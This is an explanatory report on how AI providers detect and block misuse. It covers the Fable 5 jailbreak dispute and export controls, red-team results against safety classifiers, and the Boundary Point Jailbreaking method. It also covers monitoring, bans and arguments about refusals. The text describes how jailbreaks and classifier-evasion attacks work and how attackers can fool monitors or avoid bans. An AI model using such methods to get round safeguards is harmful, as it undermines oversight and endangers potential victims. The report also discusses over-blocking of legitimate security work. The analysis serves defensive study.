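In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. The total number of mistaken bans is almost certainly lower than the 1.2 million that this rate would imply across all 11.4 million bans, because people who think they were wrongly banned have more reason to appeal than a reseller with thousands of fake accounts. But it is probably higher than 42,000, since some innocent people won't appeal and some appeals will wrongly fail.

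A provider could reduce the damage by reserving immediate bans for serious cases. In other cases, it could send a warning or restrict one ability while a person reviews the flag. Clifford lists warnings and temporary limits among the responses to users whose requests a filter repeatedly blocks. But a real attacker who receives a warning learns that the provider has noticed him.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

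To search for misuse after the fact, a provider has to store conversations. A provider that keeps records for only a week can miss a project that someone splits over a month, but keeping them longer also exposes everyone else's conversations for longer. Customers with zero data retention avoid this exposure, as the scientists on the chikungunya platform did, but the provider then can't search their conversations for misuse.

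The more false alarms a monitor raises, the more innocent people's conversations reviewers read. In the invented example, reviewers would read about 100 harmless conversations if they read only what both checks flagged, and 10,000 if they read everything the first check flagged. A more accurate monitor protects privacy as well as saving time. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. These measures make leaks less likely, but a stranger still reads the conversation.

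Governments may also request stored data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for users' content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. These are small numbers for a service with more than a billion users, but the possibility of a request could discourage people from discussing their health, politics or legal problems.

Some monitoring needs less access to private conversations. Clifford suggests reporting on broad patterns of misuse without requiring staff to examine individuals' data. Login patterns, payment details and shared infrastructure can also expose a network of fake accounts without anyone reading their messages.

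### What companies can learn from each other

OpenAI notes that people who misuse AI rarely stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages of an operation. The Chinese dating-app studio, for example, used several companies' models, and each company could see only the activity on its own models. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found, and gave Apple and Google details of how the studio disguised its apps during store reviews.

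Sharing information can also make detection more likely. If two providers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing the same operation, there is a 75% chance that at least one will notice it and can alert the other. The gain is smaller if both use similar monitors and miss the same operations.

Companies can sometimes benefit from each other's findings without exchanging conversations. OpenAI made the link to an operator it had already disrupted from a report Anthropic had published. Web addresses, account names and descriptions of an operator's methods may be enough to start an investigation, and they reveal much less about honest users than transcripts do.

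But a shared warning can spread a mistake. If several companies had automatically copied the ban on the security researcher, he could have lost access to all their models at once, and an apology from OpenAI wouldn't have restored his other accounts. Each company should therefore treat a tip as a reason to investigate, as Anthropic did in Kenya, and not as proof.

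## What happened when the US government acted against a model over a jailbreak?

In June 2026, Amazon told Anthropic that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in a new model. Amazon also told the US government, and a day later Anthropic had to take its two most capable models offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic said weaker public models could do everything the technique revealed, while officials said the technique exposed dangerous hacking abilities. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic has since proposed one.

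### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking work. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials hadn't objected.

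According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Amazon informed Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

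At 1 pm on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. At 5:21 pm, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that put the models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use them, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 pm.

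Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the company's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers asked for

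The most detailed account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has designed bug bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic sent her a copy, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they asked it to. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

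Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. It was a jailbreak in the narrow sense, since the researchers changed the wording and got help that the safeguards had blocked. But that help was very close to what is permitted, since Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws among the benign uses that its classifiers aren't meant to block.

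Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic names, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker no uplift, but weaker evidence that the technique can't. The flaws were known or planted, and Anthropic called them relatively simple, so weaker models had a fair chance of finding them. Asking Fable to "fix" more difficult code might reveal flaws that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it hasn't published a test on harder code.

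### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the danger.

Officials told reporters more, mostly anonymously. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the jailbreak as giving access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is right, the jailbreak was far more serious than Moussouris and Anthropic say. But the government hasn't published evidence for it, and finding planted flaws in a piece of code is far from enough to prove it.

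Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it no details in their first call. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic thought the finding was minor and said so, and officials may well have heard that as a refusal.

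The jailbreak probably wasn't the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. The order also covered Mythos 5, which never had most of Fable's safeguards, so a way around them would make little difference to it.

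Several lawyers and export-control experts doubted that the order was legal. The Commerce Department was using a power from a 2018 law for the first time. Experts told Reuters that export rules don't cover remote access, which is how people use these models. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), members of Congress asked what the order's legal basis was and how the department distinguished one advanced model from another. An administration official had told Axios that other models didn't reach the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration.

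Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports their fear that AI companies would try to avoid similar treatment by removing abilities defenders rely on. The signatures are strong evidence of what the profession thought about the policy, but they provide little evidence about the jailbreak itself, because Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report.

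### How well the safeguards held up

Before the release, several groups had tried to break Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. In these safeguards, a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives the test results. Some testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable.

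| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, about five more on another method | An exploit for the Firefox browser and some simpler tasks |
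| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks on Fable 5, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

The bounty results are less impressive than they look because participants couldn't automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could return to earlier points and split a task into smaller pieces, so holding it to a 5% success rate is more impressive, although Anthropic designed both the attack and the defence.

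AISI's result seems to conflict with the claim in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, summarises the result as a jailbreak for single exchanges, developed within hours and extended to agents' multi-step work within days. This summary is accurate but leaves out some important limits. AISI reported that the extended version only sometimes got the agent through several malicious steps, and that the testers couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks.

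Whether AISI's technique counts as universal depends on the definition. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once, and many of the tasks it tests are long. AISI's technique didn't meet that standard. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many requests. AISI's technique might meet that definition for single questions, since it worked in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, but AISI doesn't report how many questions it worked on. So Anthropic's claim can be true even though testers got past the safeguards within hours. An attacker who can carry out the steps himself may need only answers to single questions.

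AISI also described its results as interim. It was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 went on sale, and it warned against using the hours it had spent to compare Fable with other models. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Other models have done worse against jailbreaks. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that, of the jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Government action interrupted the testing, so 11 is a minimum. Another outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable with harmful hacking questions, and none worked. The two tests used different collections of jailbreaks, so the results don't contradict each other.

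The success rate of old jailbreak methods is now a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, which use each response to improve the next attempt.

Such attacks are harder because a plain refusal doesn't reveal how close the attempt came. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that gets around this. As CNAS explains it, the attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that the system blocks and distorts the text until some versions get through. The share that gets through serves as a score. The attacker then looks for added text that raises the score, and gradually removes the distortion while keeping the score high.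 At the end, the prompts are readable again and the added text gets them past the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying this against Fable's safeguards and didn't find a universal jailbreak, though it did get some single answers.

Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable, and it plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. By that standard, reports like Amazon's are inevitable. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release new models. Test evidence supports that argument, but it doesn't establish whether this particular jailbreak was harmless.

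### The safety margin

Fable 5 refused Amazon's request to review code partly because of its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block. The margin includes much of what Anthropic considers low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and an attacker disguises a request for an exploit so that its score falls from 90 to 40. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, the disguised request gets through. If it blocks everything above 20, the attacker needs a much better disguise, but the classifier also blocks every legitimate request that scores between 20 and 50.

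Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the material in the margin, and it classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. That seems reasonable for Amazon's finding but is harder to reconcile with AISI's, because AISI got answers about exploitation, which Anthropic considers high-risk dual use and intends to block. Weaker models may have been able to provide everything in those answers, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

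To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't cover every variation on the technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. According to Anthropic, what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

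When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit, so the new classifier achieves very little for the cases in Amazon's report. It could still be useful for harder code, where Fable is much better than Opus 4.8 and where the original dispute was least clear.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but doesn't say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that defenders do such work all day and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos. She also points out that attackers can use foreign and open-weight models instead. Her argument is strongest for simple flaws, which those models can also find, and weaker for flaws that only the most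 capable models can find, since blocking help with those delays attackers.

CAISI's view of the safeguards is unclear. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate. These accounts could both be true, because even the strongest safeguards can allow something that officials want blocked.

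Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic relaxed the rule at the centre of the dispute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, explains that the new model lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do this only by asking it to fix the code. Although Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, and Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for other work, the company reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch.

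### A scale for judging jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale combines four measures into a score from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

| Measure | What lowers the score | What raises it |
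|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

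If $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ are the scores on these measures, in the order of the table, the provisional level is

$$L = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0,\\ \text{band}(g+b+w+d) & \text{if } g > 0, \end{cases}$$

where "band" converts the total into a level. Reviewers can raise the final level above $L$ but can't lower it. They might do so if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another one.

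Anthropic illustrates the scoring with the Log4Shell flaw. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, capability gain would be high, so the assessment would continue to the other measures. If the jailbreak worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth. Reviewers could still raise the level, because the draft lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

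The same jailbreak would provide no capability gain today, so the assessment would stop at level 0 without considering that anyone could find the technique online or that it worked on the first try.

The level therefore depends heavily on what the jailbreak is compared with. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do everything in Amazon's report, the report describes a level 0 jailbreak. If the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities, as officials claimed, the level would be high or critical. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly what they disagreed about, but somebody would still have had to test the technique, and the draft doesn't specify who decides when a developer and a government disagree.

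CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA do this testing. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk. Responses would range from a repair, to restricting access to people with verified identities, to withdrawing the model. CNAS also proposes rating a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic's draft has no separate measure for depth, although depth was the main limit on AISI's jailbreak.

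The draft also leaves out whether the provider would catch the attacker. Two techniques can get the same score even if one sets off the monitors immediately and the other looks like ordinary debugging. Ease of weaponisation measures the skill and effort that prompting takes, not the cost of replacing banned accounts. Yet Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 partly by its monitoring, for which it required 30 days of data retention. A developer that used only the scale to decide what to fix first could start with a jailbreak that mostly gets attackers banned.

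The scale covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic excludes fraud that doesn't involve malware, so Ray's letters to bookkeepers wouldn't get a score however he obtained them. Open-weight models affect a jailbreak's score only as a baseline for comparison. As they improve, a jailbreak of a closed model can fall from critical to informational without anyone fixing it. The lower score correctly reflects that the jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do, but the danger to potential victims may have grown.

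No revision of the July draft seems to have appeared. In September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and linked to that draft. AISI did not help test the model before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

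## Does treating misuse as a jailbreak problem put too much weight on refusals?

People who think it does often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that refusals are overrated as a defence. The second is that all real-time blocking is overrated, including the classifiers that screen requests and answers. The third is that researchers put too much effort into jailbreaks and too little into other defences. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For instance, if users can easily talk a model out of refusing, a good classifier may still stop them. All three claims are fairly convincing for fraud, weaker for hacking, and weakest for biological weapons, where banning a user may come too late to help.

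### What a model can't know

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email, which lures someone into opening a harmful link or file, can read exactly like a marketing email. The linked page or attached file makes it malicious, and the model has access to neither. So a model can refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context himself.

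The rules for Fable 5 have the same problem. Anthropic wants that model's cybersecurity classifiers to block phishing that delivers malware. Fraud without malware is outside their scope, even though the emails used for each may be identical apart from the attachment.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these include email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also think a provider can judge an account more easily than a single request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and investigators can sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened. They don't oppose teaching models to refuse, and in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that it can put off casual attackers.

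The argument fits Ray's payment reminders, but many real misusers told the model what they were doing. The Bangladeshi operator called his program "fake_news_3.py", and the Russian procurement manager had Claude write briefings about getting around trade controls. People who hand an agent a whole project have to explain more than people who want one email. Better refusals could have stopped some of this misuse. A careful user would respond to them by explaining less, although the model might then do the work less well.

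Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to make it. They originally included sexual images of non-consenting adults as another example, but removed it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, and one that many developers make.

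That concession matters more than the list does. A developer who is willing to turn everyone away doesn't need a model that can tell who is malicious. Suppose that a share $b$ of some kind of request comes from people who intend harm. Blocking one of their requests prevents harm worth $H$ on average, and blocking an honest one costs $V$. Blocking is worthwhile when

$$bH > (1-b)V.$$

If one request in 10,000 is malicious, refusing all of them is justified only if the harm prevented by blocking the malicious one, $H$, is at least about 10,000 times the harm of refusing an honest user. $H$ is far too small for payment reminders, but it might be large enough for instructions on making a virus spread more easily. $H$ includes only harm that the refusal prevents, so it is smaller if the attacker can get the answer from another model.

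### A plan that expects jailbreaks to work

In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, Ryan Greenblatt asks how a company could prevent catastrophes if nobody learned to make refusals reliable. For biology, he assumes that would-be terrorists are not top experts and need hundreds or thousands of answers. His plan works like this:

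1. The company leaves virology and synthetic biology out of its main model's training data, then checks that the model knows little about them.
2. It trains a second model on the missing material and offers it separately, at perhaps five times the price, so that people use it only when they need to.
3. Users of the biology model prove their identity, for example with a passport. This makes a second account hard to get and gives the police someone to look for.
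4. Several different monitors check the traffic. Some might see only the request, only the answer or a paraphrase, so that a trick that fools one is less likely to fool them all.
5. Experts read the exchanges that the monitors rate most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total. If they find bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently and informs the FBI. It also bans people for attempting a jailbreak.

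The biology model also gets refusal training, but Greenblatt doesn't consider it very important. Before relying on the plan, the company would ask biologists and AI experts to get about 50 varied bioterrorism requests past it. The plan passes if the testers would almost certainly get caught.

The monitors can stop a determined attacker by catching a single request, whereas refusals would have to hold on nearly every one. Greenblatt supposes that an attacker needs 100 answers and is skilled enough to have only a 5% chance of being caught on each request. The chance of catching the attacker before they finish is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If 200 such attackers tried, about one would still get through. Greenblatt therefore suggests that the company shut the biology model down, or make the monitoring much more reliable, once the FBI has more than three open investigations.

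The chance of catching someone drops when they make fewer requests, to 79% for a person who needs 30 answers and 40% for one who needs ten. Greenblatt acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough for a terrorist, though he doubts it.

The calculation also treats each request as an independent chance to catch the attacker. Someone who can fool all the monitors at once will probably fool them on the hundredth request as well as the first. If one attacker in ten has such a method, more than 10% of attackers will get through instead of 0.6%. Resold accounts would also weaken the passport check, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the plan does nothing about open-weight models.

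Experts also take time to get to a suspicious exchange, so Greenblatt suggests pausing accounts that have many requests awaiting review and sending moderately suspicious requests to a weaker model, much as Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. His plan is a good argument that a company can manage without reliable refusals, but it doesn't show that a company can manage without real-time blocking, because both of these measures stop people in real time.

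### Can attackers fool the monitors?

Monitors are usually AI models too, so people can trick them. This is the main reason to keep working on adversarial robustness, which is getting models to behave as intended even when someone tries to make them fail. A company whose monitors are easy to fool will either miss more misuse or have to pay people to read many more conversations.

Greenblatt answers that attackers would need many attempts to find a trick that fools every monitor, and the company would ban them first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* offers some evidence on this. The institute's automated attack beat Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries, which cost roughly $330, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000, which cost roughly $210. But the institute used accounts exempt from bans, and it says repeated flags would probably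 get an ordinary account banned.

If the classifier blocks half of the 660,000 queries and the provider bans an account after 100 blocks, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. That is probably too many for one person, but Anthropic says Moonshot used more than that in ten days. The attack is also hard to build. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

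An attacker learns something from every block. A monitor that silently marks a conversation for later review avoids this, but it lets the answer through. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries, which can catch an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak.

Refusals and classifiers can also make monitoring more effective, because they force people to try more often. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, and each attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban. If the model answers everything, the provider has a 63% chance of banning him before he finishes. If he needs five attempts per answer, the chance rises to 99%. The actual chance might be higher still, because repeated rewording after a refusal looks suspicious. This doesn't help against someone who arrives with a jailbreak that already works or who splits the project into requests that the model will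 answer. Others will take their project to a model that refuses less.

The institute's attack also shows that, at least on these systems, the classifiers were a harder barrier than the model's own refusals. The attack targeted only the classifiers. To get past the refusals, the institute added a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and it says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop.

### What attack success rate leaves out

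Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define a common version. A researcher takes $n$ harmful requests and allows up to $K$ answers to each. Let $y_{it}$ be the model's answer to request $q_i$ on attempt $t$, and let a judge $J$ give 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big],$$

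where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A request counts as a success if any of its answers does, so a researcher can raise the score by allowing more attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time scores about 60% with 90 independent attempts.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three small models. One judge, which only looked for stock phrases of refusal, counted 96% as successes, while another, which rated how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 answers selected from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English. Two of the three models date from 2023, so the figures aren't a guide to current risks, but the same mistake is possible with any model.

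Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreak studies treat safety as the refusal of harmful prompts. Jailbreak studies also often compare success rates that measure different things. The paper likens this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which nobody would accept.

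Even with a good judge, an answer may be less accurate than the model could have given without the jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) proposed measuring this loss separately from the success rate. Anthropic's case for its 2025 safeguards included evidence that jailbreaks made answers worse, but newer models lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, but Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost only 7.7%. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus lost about 2%.

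Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. But their main tests were multiple-choice questions. In an early experiment on a task for agents, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, so jailbroken models may still perform substantially worse on long projects.

A correct answer may still give the attacker no uplift, and the dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about this. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument that the information bioterrorists might want from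 a model is readily available online. Their claim that the physical work is the hard part has held up better. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), models gave novices no significant overall advantage.

Success rates also don't reflect the attacker's option of using a different model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. An attacker who can use any of these models can choose the one that costs least to jailbreak. These figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

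An attack that sends hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries can have the same success rate as one that works on the first try, although a provider would notice the first much more easily. The cost model of Clymer and colleagues accounts for this difference by including the time an attacker loses to bans.

### Jailbreaks that attackers may be saving

Published cases of misuse include few sophisticated jailbreaks, but there may be more in future. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that someone with a good jailbreak may do better to wait for a stronger model, because using the jailbreak makes the provider more likely to find and fix it.

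Suppose the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every $h$ months. If it works, it is worth 1 today and gains another 1 each time the abilities of models double, which takes $\tau$ months. After a wait of $\Delta$ months, its expected value is

$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right),$$

and the best time to wait is

$$\Delta^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2} - \tau\right).$$

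The essay uses a doubling time of about 4.3 months, estimated from the length of tasks that models can complete. Waiting then makes sense only if the half-life is more than about three months. If it is a year, the attacker does best by waiting 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value.

Nobody has published the half-life of a private jailbreak. The essay compares jailbreaks with undisclosed software flaws, which by one estimate last a median of about five years. Known jailbreaks seem to lose their usefulness much faster, since the security company 0DIN found far fewer that worked on Fable 5 than on older Claude models, although it couldn't finish testing.

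The model also leaves out reasons not to wait. Someone who wants to influence an election next month can't wait until next year for a better AI model. A careful attacker might use a jailbreak a few times now without losing it, and an open-weight model might make the jailbreak unnecessary in the meantime. So the argument is a good reason not to assume that jailbreaks will stay rare, but it isn't evidence that anyone has a stockpile.

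If people are stockpiling jailbreaks, classifiers trained on known attacks may miss them when they are first used. A company would then have to catch the attackers by monitoring what they do with the model, so monitoring is a useful precaution even for a company that rarely sees a jailbreak.

### Fraud, hacking and biological weapons

How much refusals and blocking matter depends on how many requests an attacker needs, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how many honest people want the same help. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

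| | Fraud | Cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests needed | Often thousands, spread over many victims | From a few for one task to thousands for a campaign | Probably dozens or more for a novice, perhaps only a few for an expert |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Banks can sometimes recover the money | Victims can usually restore systems, but not the secrecy of stolen data | No |
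| Honest people with similar requests | Almost anyone who writes to customers | Programmers and security staff | A much smaller group of scientists |

Ray's letter looks innocent, so a classifier is no more likely than the model to block it. This makes it easy to overrate both refusals and other real-time blocks as defences against fraud, though they can still stop a fraudster who explains his plan. Later detection is valuable here because a scam network that writes to thousands of people leaves a long record, and a ban halfway through protects everyone it hasn't reached yet. A bookkeeper who phones the supplier can also stop Ray, even if no AI company detects him.

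The answer is less clear for hacking. Greenblatt expected models to do damage mainly by making hackers' work cheaper. Because thousands of people already hack for a living, he estimated that a company might keep the damage below $100 million by limiting criminals to fewer than about 100,000 requests. That is $1,000 of damage per request, which may have been reasonable for GPT-4. But GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, and a single attack on a popular browser could reach a huge number of people.

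Some attacks also finish before a later review could stop them, such as the ShinyHunters break-in, which took about three hours. So real-time blocking is more useful against hacking than Greenblatt's estimate implies, at least on models that can do things open-weight models can't. It also hinders legitimate work more than it does in most fields, because people who repair software need much of the same help as attackers.

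Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models away from criminals may take resources from improving cyber infrastructure. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting models gains a few months at most, and that governments should help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves. They are right that these places need help whatever AI companies do. But a company that spent less on classifiers wouldn't necessarily spend the savings on a hospital's computers, and the hospital could use those few months to patch them.

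For biological weapons, the case against real-time blocking is weak. Banning an account afterwards can't reverse an epidemic, and relatively few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous help. The classifiers have also improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system much like Fable 5's, in which the first stage can flag more because its flags don't automatically lead to a refusal. CNAS reports that 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences in January 2026 produced no universal jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking appeared a month later, so classifiers alone aren't a sufficient defence.

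Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Unlike any one company's classifiers, these checks apply whichever model a terrorist used. Classifiers still help, though, because a supplier can miss a dangerous order, and a terrorist who got poor advice from a model is less likely to know what to order.

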